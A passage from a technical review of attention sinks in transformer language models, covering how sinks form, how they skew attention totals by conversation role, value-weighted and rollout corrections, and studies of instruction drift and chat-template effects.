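These results fit the mixing account but don't rule out other explanations. Longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens, so idle heads would need stronger sinks there even if mixing did no harm. In the Gemma 7B test, removing the opening token may do more than remove the sink. Barbero and colleagues found that in small models that always saw this token first in training, removing it raised the loss, the average prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma 7B similarly depends on the token, the change may have spread further because the model was no longer working properly.

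The accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, a sink lets a head put that weight where it has little effect on the output, and training may favour this because it reduces mixing between tokens.

### How a model builds a sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how every later token can pick out the first one in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors. The first layer's feed-forward part turns the vector for position one into a signal with three extremely large entries. GPT-2 also adds the same learned constant to every query. This constant lines up with the keys that the signal produces, so it raises the first token's score in every row.

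They changed parts of this mechanism and measured the average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.563 |
| Set the opening token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Remove the learned constant from the queries | 0.251 |
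| Skip all feed-forward parts | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

The sink depended almost entirely on the token's position and hardly at all on its identity. The other parts matter too, but removing any one of them leaves a substantial sink, so something else must also contribute.

This exact mechanism can't be universal, because many newer models have strong sinks without a learned constant in their queries or learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks arise from different parts in different architectures, and that a fix for one architecture may fail in another.

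Peng and colleagues found a different route to attention sinks in Llama models, which begins with the causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention part returns its value vector unmixed. Every other token gets an average of several value vectors, which partly cancel out. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers amplify this difference until the first token has a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, which later heads can detect.

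An experiment by Siquan Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Peng and colleagues, supports this account. They turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink just by blocking it from attending to anything before it. Being first seems to matter mainly because the first token has only itself to attend to.

The number of layers it takes for a sink to form varies. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the very large vector in Qwen3-4B to layer 7 and found that sinks appear one layer after the vector does. Averages over all layers therefore combine early layers without a strong sink and later layers dominated by one.

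Some models rely on a particular token for their attention sink. When Peng and colleagues removed the special opening token from the input of Mistral-7B-v0.3, the overall sink rate fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back each token can attend, so later tokens in training often could not see the first one. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the opening token barely changed the sink rate from the third layer onwards, which went from 95.39% to 95.35%.

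Mistral's loss also fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, when the sink disappeared. A working model therefore doesn't always need a sink on its first token. But the texts were at most 64 tokens long, and too much mixing should be a bigger problem in longer texts, so this is only weak evidence against the mixing account.

### Sinks on other tokens

Tokens other than the first can also become sinks, so giving the first token's column of the matrix its own label may not isolate them all. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found sinks on the first and 11th tokens in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In DeepSeek-14B, the first three tokens were all sinks, and two of them came from the chat template. An analysis that removed only the first token would still count attention to the other two under whichever role the template tokens belong to.

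Wong and colleagues also describe weaker attention sinks, which they call secondary sinks. In one text that DeepSeek-14B processed, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved normally up to layer 22. A feed-forward network then turned their vectors towards the direction of the first token's vector, and they began to attract attention. Across the texts, secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers. They tended to appear where the first token's sink was weakest, so they may partly compensate for that weakness.

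The researchers looked for secondary sinks in 11 model families. Several generations of Qwen models had them, while CodeLlama and several other families did not. Secondary sinks usually form on tokens that carry little meaning and can appear anywhere in the generated text. The tests used long solutions to math problems, where the sinks would fall mostly in the model's own reasoning and increase the total for assistant text.

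It is less clear that these later sinks are empty. Rizwan and colleagues mention a competing view that models use sinks to store information for later. Under a causal mask, the first token can't store anything about the rest of the text because it can't attend to later tokens. A token at position 2768 can attend to everything before it, so it could hold a summary of that text. Excluding attention to it from the totals might therefore remove something useful.

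### What a sink does to role totals

There are three obvious ways to treat the first token of the ten-token row.

| Treatment of the first token | First token | System | User | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own role | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Part of the system prompt | – | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Excluded, with the rest rescaled to one | – | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The system prompt's share of the attention is 6%, 15% or 66%, depending entirely on how the analyst treats the sink token. If the conversation opens directly with the system prompt, a simple script will produce the 66% figure, which would make it look as if the model is attending closely to its instructions.

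Changes over time can be even more misleading, because attention to instructions can appear to rise, fall or stay the same depending on how the first token is counted. Suppose that later in the conversation the first token's share rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and the shares of the other roles halve. If the first token counts as system text, attention to the system prompt rises from 0.66 to 0.83. If it is a separate role, attention to the system prompt falls from 0.06 to 0.03. If it is excluded, the system prompt's share stays at 0.15.

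Sinks distort ratios between two ordinary roles less than they distort totals. Within a single row, the user's text gets 2.4 times as much attention as the assistant's however large the sink is, provided neither group contains a sink. The log-ratio that Lin, Liu and colleagues use to compare user evidence with assistant commitments has this advantage, but strategy-relevant attention falls whenever weight moves from the strategy text to the first token.

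In RAVE, the study of image attention by Leng and colleagues, the sink can fall under different roles in the two models. One model has a default system prompt, and its system total includes the sink if the first token is counted as part of that prompt, as seems natural. The other, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, has no default system prompt, so its system total is zero. Since the first token can't be part of the answer, any attention to it in this model must count towards the image or the question.

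This could make two similar models look very different. Suppose both give 50% of their attention to the first token, 20% to the image, 15% to the question and 15% to the answer. The model with a system prompt would show 50% for the system and 15% for the question. The other would show 0% for the system and, if the first token counts as part of the question, 65% for the question. The second model would seem to attend to the question more than four times as much, purely because of its template. Analysts need to exclude the first token from both models' totals before comparing them.

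### Excluding the sink or giving it its own role

Excluding the sink makes sense when comparing how much attention different content gets. In the ten-token row, all three ordinary roles were below the uniform baseline. With the first token excluded, the baseline for the remaining nine tokens is 0.111, and the user's text gets 1.35 times that per token, compared with 0.45 times for the system prompt. This seems a fairer description of how the head distributes attention across content. Since the first token usually has a small value vector, excluding it also tends to remove little of what the head copies.

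But rescaling treats nearly idle heads as if they were as active as the others. Consider two heads:

| | First token | System | User | System share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 75% |
| Head B | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 25% |

Averaging the rescaled shares gives the system prompt 50%, although head A barely attends to anything except the first token. Adding the original weights before dividing gives the system prompt 0.215 out of 0.820, or 26%. This method is usually better because head A influences the result in proportion to how much it attends to content.

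Excluding the sink also hides changes in how much attention it receives. A growing share of attention on the first token may mean that more heads are idle, but totals rescaled without that token won't show the growth.

Reporting the sink as its own role is the better default, because readers can then calculate the rescaled shares themselves, and they couldn't recover the sink from those shares alone. This role should include any template tokens that behave as sinks from the early layers onwards. Secondary sinks are harder to classify because they exist only in some layers and may carry information. One option is to leave them in their ordinary role and check whether the result changes without them. To find them, Wong and colleagues look for tokens whose vectors are almost parallel to the first token's (a cosine similarity above 0.95), which takes less computation than searching every attention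 matrix.

### Models that reduce or absorb sinks

In some newer architectures, a head can put little weight on every token without using a sink token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, add a sink term to each head's softmax denominator that belongs to no token. Xiao and colleagues tried adding 1 to the denominator, whereas gpt-oss learns the size of the term for each head.

With a sink term, the rows of an attention matrix can sum to less than one. If the sink term in the ten-token row absorbed the whole 0.60, the nine other tokens would keep their weights and the row would sum to 0.40. Software that rescales such rows to one without documenting it would produce the same numbers as excluding the sink. A comparison with an older model would then show a large rise in attention to every role.

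Gated attention instead multiplies a head's output, after the value vectors have been combined, by numbers between zero and one that depend on the attending token. When these numbers are close to zero, so is the head's output, wherever its attention went. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues introduced this design in 2025 and found that it cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. With one gate score shared across heads, the share was 30.1%.

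In gated models, the attention weights in each row still sum to one, but they no longer reliably show how much a head copies. If a head gives the user's text 0.24 of its attention and its gate is 0.1 throughout, it contributes as much from that text as an ungated head with a weight of 0.024. An idle head in an older, ungated model would put most of its attention on the first token. In a gated model, it might instead spread its attention over the user's text and the system prompt, raising both totals without affecting the output. Role totals from the two kinds of model are therefore not comparable, even with the sink excluded from both.

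Peng and colleagues confirmed that gating can remove the sink almost entirely. In models of about a billion parameters, it reduced the sink rate from 54% to 0.5% at one training setting and from 68% to 0.8% at another. They also tested a method that strengthens the sink by reserving part of the residual stream for the first token. At the first setting, this raised the sink rate to 71%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 52.3% for the ordinary model, 54.6% with gating and 54.6% with the stronger sink.

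That result fits the idea that heads need some reliable way to do nothing, whether through a gate or a sink. It is hard to reconcile with the view that sinks are simply harmful or the view that they are indispensable. Peng and colleagues suggest that a higher sink rate is associated with better performance, but their own gated models are a clear exception. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence against that association. They partly weakened the sink in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without retraining it, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. They conclude that sinks are useful but can be too dominant.

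In a September 2026 comparison by Rizwan and colleagues, gating did not reproduce its published effect. They trained four models that differ only in how they combine information across tokens and layers: one with ordinary softmax attention, one with gates added, and two that mixed linear attention with gated softmax attention. One of the mixed models could also attend to the outputs of earlier layers. All four had only about a million parameters, a thousand times fewer than the models of Peng and colleagues, so the result probably reflects their very small size more than it reflects gating in general.

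They also found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, and concluded that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. The objective's role fits with the finding of Gu and colleagues that the sink's position depends on the training objective and the data. But the architecture appears to matter too, since replacing softmax with sigmoid attention also prevented sinks.

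Sink mass varied independently of how well the models recalled facts from different parts of the text, so a low sink mass is not evidence that a model uses its whole context evenly. Kimi K3, a model with a context window of one million tokens, motivated the comparison, but Rizwan and colleagues have so far only committed to a protocol for measuring sinks in it. The measurement would cover only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, all of them gated, because the other 69 use linear attention and have no softmax weights to add up.

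## Weighting attention by what each token contributes

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to it. This is usually what happens with attention sinks. Researchers therefore need the value vectors as well as the attention matrix to measure how much each token role contributes to the output.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced the standard correction. They write a head's output at position $i$ as

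$$o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j$$

where $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's final matrix. Their norm-based measure of a token's contribution is the length, or norm, of its term in this sum, which equals $A_{ij}\lVert\tilde{v}_j\rVert$.

In the ten-token row, suppose the first token's value vector has a length of 0.1 and the others have a length of 1.

| Role | Attention mass | Weight times length | Share |
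|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.06 | 13% |
| System | 0.06 | 0.06 | 13% |
| User | 0.24 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Assistant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 22% |

The first token's share falls from 60% to 13%, and the share for the user's text rises from 24% to 52%. Leaving out the first token gives the user's text a similar share, 60%, but weighting doesn't require the analyst to decide which tokens to leave out.

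A length of 0.1 is realistic. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model. The paper describes this as 3 to 10 times smaller, although a ratio of 0.05 is 20 times smaller. As the ratio goes from 0.05 to 0.30, the first token's share in the ten-token row would rise from 7% to 31%, so it's better to measure the lengths than to assume them.

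The correction also doesn't always lower the sink's rank. Mudarisov and colleagues checked which token had the largest product of weight and length in each row. In about 60% of Llama-3.2-1B's heads, the first token still had the largest product more often than either the attending token or all the other tokens combined. In LLaMA2-7B, a token other than the first or the attending one usually had the largest product.

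Kobayashi and colleagues developed the measure on BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's separator tokens get a lot of attention, but their attention weights and vector lengths tend to cancel out. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens and only −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports an earlier suggestion that BERT's heads attend to separators when they have nothing useful to copy.

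Common words also had shorter value vectors. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and 0.06 with attention weight. If newer models show the same pattern, attention mass overstates the contribution of any role whose text contains many common words. The error should be modest for most tokens, since vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average.

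Showing that the corrected numbers are more accurate is harder. Translation offers a rare test because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to recover these pairs from a translation model's attention. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using weight times length. A dedicated word-alignment program scored 28.4%. Averaged over all layers, the two attention methods had error rates of 68.5% and 60.4%, so choosing the right layer mattered far more than correcting for length.

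### When vectors cancel

Lengths add up only if the vectors point in the same direction. The user's four tokens in the ten-token row have weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.06. If their value vectors all point the same way, they add a vector of length 0.24. If the vectors are at right angles, the combined length is only 0.12. In other directions, they could cancel out completely. The norm-based total is 0.24 in every case.

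Because vectors can cancel, different attention weights can also produce the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) points out that infinitely many sets of weights can do so when the text has more tokens than each value vector has entries, as nearly every chat does. The paper proposes removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, and calls what remains the effective attention.

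Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use direction more fully. Their measure compares each token's term with the output it helped to produce:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot A_{ij}\tilde{v}_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = A_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert\tilde{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,\tilde{v}_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A token has a negative contribution weight when its value vector is more than 90 degrees from the output, but the weights in each row still sum to one.

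To see the difference, suppose each value vector in the ten-token row has two entries. Each user token's vector is (1, 0), each system token's is (0, 1), each assistant token's is (−1, 0), and the first token's is (−0.1, 0). These vectors have the same lengths as before, so the norm-based shares don't change.

| Role | Weighted vector | Norm-based share | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (−0.06, 0) | 13% | −48% |
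| System | (0, 0.06) | 13% | 36% |
| User | (0.24, 0) | 52% | 192% |
| Assistant | (−0.10, 0) | 22% | −80% |
| Total | (0.08, 0.06) | 100% | 100% |

The output has a length of 0.1. For the user's text, the dot product with the output is 0.24 × 0.08, or 0.0192, and dividing by 0.1² gives 1.92, or 192%. The share is above 100% because the first token and the assistant's text cancel part of what the user's text contributes.

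Contribution weights can be added up within a role, but they become very large when a head's output is near zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's main version reduces this problem by comparing each token's term with the combined output of all heads in the layer. A head with almost no output then has little influence on the result, whereas averaging attention weights gives every head the same influence.

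### Testing contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by several measures in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity. If a measure is good, removing its top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing its bottom tokens should barely change it. In the main test, on math problems, contribution weights did best on both counts at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst. Adding direction to the measure improved the results more than adding length did.

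In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights among tokens other than the first. Multiplying attention weight by length raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. So even among these tokens, attention weight is only a rough guide to contribution.

For the first token, attention explained 8% of the variation. On average, this token received 70.8% of the attention and contributed 14.2% of the output. The paper's table lists the same figures for the 3B Llama model, which may be a copying error. In the 1B model, the first token received 63.2% of the attention and contributed 24.3% of the output.

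The removal tests protected sinks, which the researchers regard as having no meaning of their own. Without this protection, ranking by attention removed the sinks first and the models broke down immediately, while ranking by contribution weight caused a more gradual decline. This makes contribution weights look better, but it also shows that a token with a small average contribution can be essential to the model.

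### Sinks that push back

Sinks may matter partly because of the direction of their value vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which had a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues found similar median cosines for the sink, from −0.1 to −0.2, in all five of their models.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks suppress noise through this opposition. A head gives small weights to many tokens that have little to do with the current one. Those tokens' value vectors point partly in the same direction, so their small contributions add up to a drift that way. A sink vector that points the other way cancels some of the drift.

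They describe the effect with a simple model. Let $\alpha$ be the attention weight on the sink, $s$ the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ the length of the weighted average of the other value vectors, and $\gamma$ the dot product of the sink's vector with that average. The length of the head's output is then

$$\lVert o\rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

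Suppose the sink's vector has a length of 0.1 and the other tokens' vectors have a length of 1. The cosine is −0.2 between the sink and each other token, and 0.2 between any two other tokens. If the head spreads the rest of its attention evenly over many tokens, $\kappa^2$ is about 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.02. The output has a length of 0.45 with no attention on the sink and 0.10 with all of it on the sink. It is shortest, at 0.08, when the sink gets 88%. So a head's output can be shorter if the head leaves a little attention on other tokens, because the sink's vector cancels part of what they add.

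To test whether this matters, the researchers shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B model. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, though it should have changed little if sinks only absorbed spare attention. This is good evidence that the sink's value vector does something useful, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from opposing other tokens. Later layers may have adapted during training to a small constant from the sink. Changing only the vector's direction, not its length, would be a better test.

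### The same attention pattern with a different effect

Sinks do not always contribute much less than their attention suggests. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found an exception in models that accept images. They looked for image tokens that lay outside the object the question was about but received at least 100 times an even share of the attention to the image.

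Four of their models had strong image sinks and let every token attend to all earlier ones. Three Google Gemma-4 models also had strong image sinks, but most of their layers restrict attention to a sliding window. The table compares two quantities in the layer where the sinks are strongest: the sinks' share of the attention to the image, and the length of the vector they add relative to the head's whole output.

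| Models | Share of attention to the image | Length relative to the output | Cosine between output with and without the sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four full-attention models | 0.29–0.77 | 0.03–0.16 | 0.98 or more |
| Three Gemma-4 models | 0.62–0.80 | 1.00–1.20 | 0.02–0.67 |

In the full-attention models, the image sinks had short value vectors, and leaving them out barely changed the direction of the output. In Gemma-4, the value vectors had ordinary lengths and the sinks dominated the output. A ratio above 1 means that other tokens partly cancelled what the sinks added. Attention weights alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

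The sliding window seems to explain much of the difference. In those Gemma-4 layers, the question was too far from the opening text to attend to the sink there. Zhang, Martin and colleagues shrank the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261 so that the whole prompt fitted in the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 0.51–0.60 to 0.14–0.19, and the text before the image got 0.37–0.49. Shrinking the image also made it less detailed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the window.

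In the four full-attention models, the sink in the opening text also added a non-negligible amount, 0.38 to 0.66 times the length of the head's output. This is much more than the 14.2% contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the gap probably arises because Zhang, Martin and colleagues compare the sink with each head's own output. In an idle head, the sink can make up most of that output even though the head adds very little to the layer.

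### Information mixes between layers

Each of these corrections covers only a single layer. But by the middle of the network, each position also holds information that earlier layers moved there from other tokens, which may have a different role.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* found that tokens mix heavily and that the original token becomes harder to identify from its vector in later layers, although some of its identity remains. Most of the mixing was local, and distant tokens became important only in the last layers. Mixing may therefore distort role totals less than totals for single words, since a token's neighbours usually have the same role. Exceptions include tokens near a boundary between roles and template tokens that follow a whole message.

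Attention rollout tries to trace attention back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, account for the vector already at each position by averaging the attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, in which each token attends only to itself:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Researchers usually average the attention heads in each layer first. They then multiply the attention matrices of successive layers, which sums over every path from an original token to a later position.

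This example uses a two-layer model and a three-token sequence, with one token each from the system prompt, the user and the reply. These are the invented attention weights before and after averaging with the identity matrix, with the attended tokens ordered system prompt, user, reply.

| Layer and attending token | Attention weights | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, system | 1.00, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0, 0 |
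| Layer 1, user | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| Layer 1, reply | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| Layer 2, reply | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |

There are three paths from the system token to the reply in layer 2:

- Directly from the system position: 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05
- Through the user position: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16
- Through the reply's own position: 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055

Rollout gives the system token a weight of 0.265, the user token 0.295 and the reply token 0.44. In the layer 2 attention matrix, the user token gets eight times as much weight as the system token. The two are nearly equal after rollout because the user position had already taken in a lot from the system token.

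### How well rollout works

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout was hardly better than using that layer's weights.

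The improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each token's vector. The correlation was 0.09 for the last layer's attention and 0.13 for rollout, too low for either to be much use as a guide to which words mattered.

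Rollout's results depend heavily on the assumption that attention and the existing vector contribute equally. If attention supplies only a tenth of each new vector in the three-token example, the system token's share falls from 26.5% to 3.5%, and the user token's from 29.5% to 9.2%. The real proportions vary between layers and positions, and rollout doesn't measure them. It also leaves out the lengths and directions of value vectors, and everything the feed-forward parts do.

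Sinks make this worse in chat models. Since the first token attends only to itself, any weight that reaches it during rollout stays there. Suppose every later token gives the first token 60% of its attention in each layer. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix, so 30% of the remaining weight moves to the first token at each layer. After ten layers, the first token has 97% of the total, even if its value vector is so short that heads copy almost nothing from it. Abnar and Zuidema tested models without a causal mask and warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models with one. They recommended adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but that alone wouldn't remove a sink.

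*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a text-generating model, using a dataset in which the answer to each question appears in a passage. Rollout had an average precision of 23.1% at finding the relevant text. AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7%. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing method, who acknowledge that rollout was designed for a different kind of model. A more basic limitation is that rollout ignores the model's output probabilities, so it can't separate the tokens that favoured an answer from those that counted against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) similarly notes that in image classifiers rollout gives the same result whichever class scores highest.

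More recent work makes narrower claims about rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says rollout describes how attention could pass information along, and cautions that it doesn't track how the model's internal vectors change.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, correct for value vectors before combining the layers. Their method, ALTI, measures how much each token contributes to the result of the whole attention block, including the vector already at the position and the rescaling step, layer normalization. They report that its explanations were more faithful than those of gradient-based methods. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that ALTI scores tokens by their distance from the result, which can't distinguish a token that reinforces the result from one that opposes it. Contribution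 weights make that distinction, but only within one layer. Other researchers have tried using the effects of removing text to learn how much each head's attention should count, instead of fixing the proportions in advance.

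## What role totals have shown in conversations and agents

Researchers have mostly used role totals to explain failures, such as a chatbot that stops following its instructions or overlooks something the user told it. Four studies, two from 2024 and two from 2026, also test their explanations by making changes to the attention weights or the text that should alter the model's behaviour if the explanations are right. All four add up plain attention weights, without correcting for value vectors or for mixing between layers.

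### Instruction drift and attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompt during a long conversation. They gave two copies of the same model their own system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have to reply in French, for example, and the other to sound joyful. To test the French speaker at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question about what to do in London as a tourist, and ran a language detector on the reply. Each of their 100 system prompts came with a short program that scored replies from 0 to 1, so the scoring needed no human or AI judge.

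In 200 conversations with another chatbot, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less and gradually began to follow the other chatbot's. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. The paper calls this instruction drift.

To look for a cause, the researchers tracked the system prompt's attention mass in one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The mass stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before its next one. They call this decline attention decay.

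As noted earlier, some decline would occur under even attention too. Suppose the system prompt and every message have 100 tokens each. The system prompt's share under even attention would be:

| Point in the conversation | Visible tokens | System prompt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the first reply | 200 | 50% |
| End of the first reply | 300 | 33% |
| Start of the second reply | 400 | 25% |
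| End of the second reply | 500 | 20% |

If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the system prompt's share would fall as the conversation grew, both during replies and between them. The head differed from this pattern only during replies, when its attention to the system prompt barely fell. The added length of the user's message accounts for at least part of the drop between replies.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the pattern. They prove that, in a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers, if the system prompt's token vectors lie in a narrow cone, generated tokens stay close to that cone. Unrelated text from a user can widen the cone. On this view, the user's messages dilute the system prompt, rather than the model's own replies. But the proof concerns the directions of vectors, not attention weights, so it only suggests why attention might fall.

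The measurement is limited to one head of LLaMA2-7B, which had no chat training and is not the model that showed the drift. LLaMA2-7B-chat gave the system prompt more attention, but the decay remained. The researchers' attention sum starts at the first position, so it may include the attention sink. Li and colleagues say that their observation shows only the "co-occurrence" of drift and decay.

### Forcing more attention onto the prompt

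If the model drifts because it attends too little to the system prompt, making it attend more should help. Li and colleagues tested this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the attention weights while the model runs. Let $\pi$ be the system prompt's attention mass in one row of one head, and let $k$ be an exponent between 0 and 1. The new weights are

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,A_{ij} & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,A_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

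The system prompt's mass changes from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, and the row still sums to one. With a mass of 0.25 and an exponent of 0.5, the new mass is 0.5, so every weight on the system prompt doubles and every other weight shrinks by a third. A smaller exponent increases the mass more, and an exponent of 1 changes nothing.

Split-softmax raises attention to the system prompt proportionally most where that attention is lowest. With the same exponent, a mass of 0.01 rises tenfold to 0.10, while a mass of 0.81 rises only to 0.90. Because the method applies to every head, it most changes those with almost no attention on the system prompt, including any that serve unrelated functions. This could be one reason why it harms other abilities.

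Li and colleagues measured that harm with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. With all three methods, better adherence to the system prompt came with lower MMLU scores. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to the system prompt as the other two did.

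The results over time fit the attention explanation less well. When the two methods lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and repetition did better in later rounds, where attention decay should be greatest. Repetition may have an advantage because it puts a fresh copy of the instructions near the reply, although it also uses space in the context window.

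Split-softmax is good evidence that attention to the system prompt affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that attention decay causes the drift, because extra attention to an instruction could improve adherence whatever the cause. A more direct test would hold the system prompt's attention at its first-round level and see whether the drift disappears.

### What chat templates do to attention

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked why models trained to follow instructions sometimes get worse at using information the user provides. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside a long, irrelevant text and checked whether the model could recall it. They tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, comparing each chat version with the pretrained model it came from.

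Most of the chat models made more errors than their pretrained versions. The same models made far fewer errors when the researchers gave them plain text without the chat template. Instruction training had therefore not erased their ability to find the sentence, but something about the template seemed to interfere with it.

Wang and colleagues ran 400 retrieval tests per model, with texts of 200 to 4,000 tokens, and recorded the attention row used to produce the next token of the answer. Each input contained the text, a question and the beginning of an answer. They compared inputs with and without a chat template, which labelled the text and question as the user's and the beginning of the answer as the assistant's. The words were otherwise the same. In every model, adding the template lowered the share of attention on the user's tokens and raised the share on the assistant's.

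This is a better comparison than most because each group contains the same words in both conditions. The researchers also left out the template tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, so the template tokens don't take a direct share of the total.

However, their choice of head probably exaggerates the effect. They read one head in a middle layer, chosen because it gave the user's tokens the most attention without the template. Suppose one head gives the user's tokens 0.8 of its attention without the template and 0.6 with it, while another gives them 0.6 without it and 0.8 with it. The template doesn't change the average across the two heads, but the selection rule picks the first, so the measured attention falls by 0.2. Repeating the measurement with a head chosen under the template would show how much of the shift comes from this selection.

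A fall in attention to the user's tokens also doesn't always cause errors. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 found the hidden sentence with perfect accuracy in texts of under 4,000 tokens, even though this attention fell noticeably.

### Steering attention back to the user

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the shift. In one head per layer, they multiplied the attention weights on everything except the user's tokens by a factor between 0 and 1, then rescaled the row to sum to 1. If the user's tokens start with a total weight of 0.40 and the factor is 0.5, the total for the other tokens falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and the user's share rises to 0.40 divided by 0.70, or 0.57.

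The method was tested on only two models because it needs a custom attention implementation. Besides the hidden-sentence test, the evaluation used QuAC, which asks questions about a passage, and DROP, which also requires steps such as adding numbers or sorting facts from the passage.

| Test | Model | With template | With template and steering | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.9917 | 0.9935 | 0.9975 |
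| Hidden sentence | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.9207 | 0.9375 | 0.9578 |
| QuAC | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.20 | 22.20 | – |
| QuAC | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 18.60 | 19.00 | – |
| DROP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.22 | 44.16 | – |
| DROP | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.20 | 45.84 | – |

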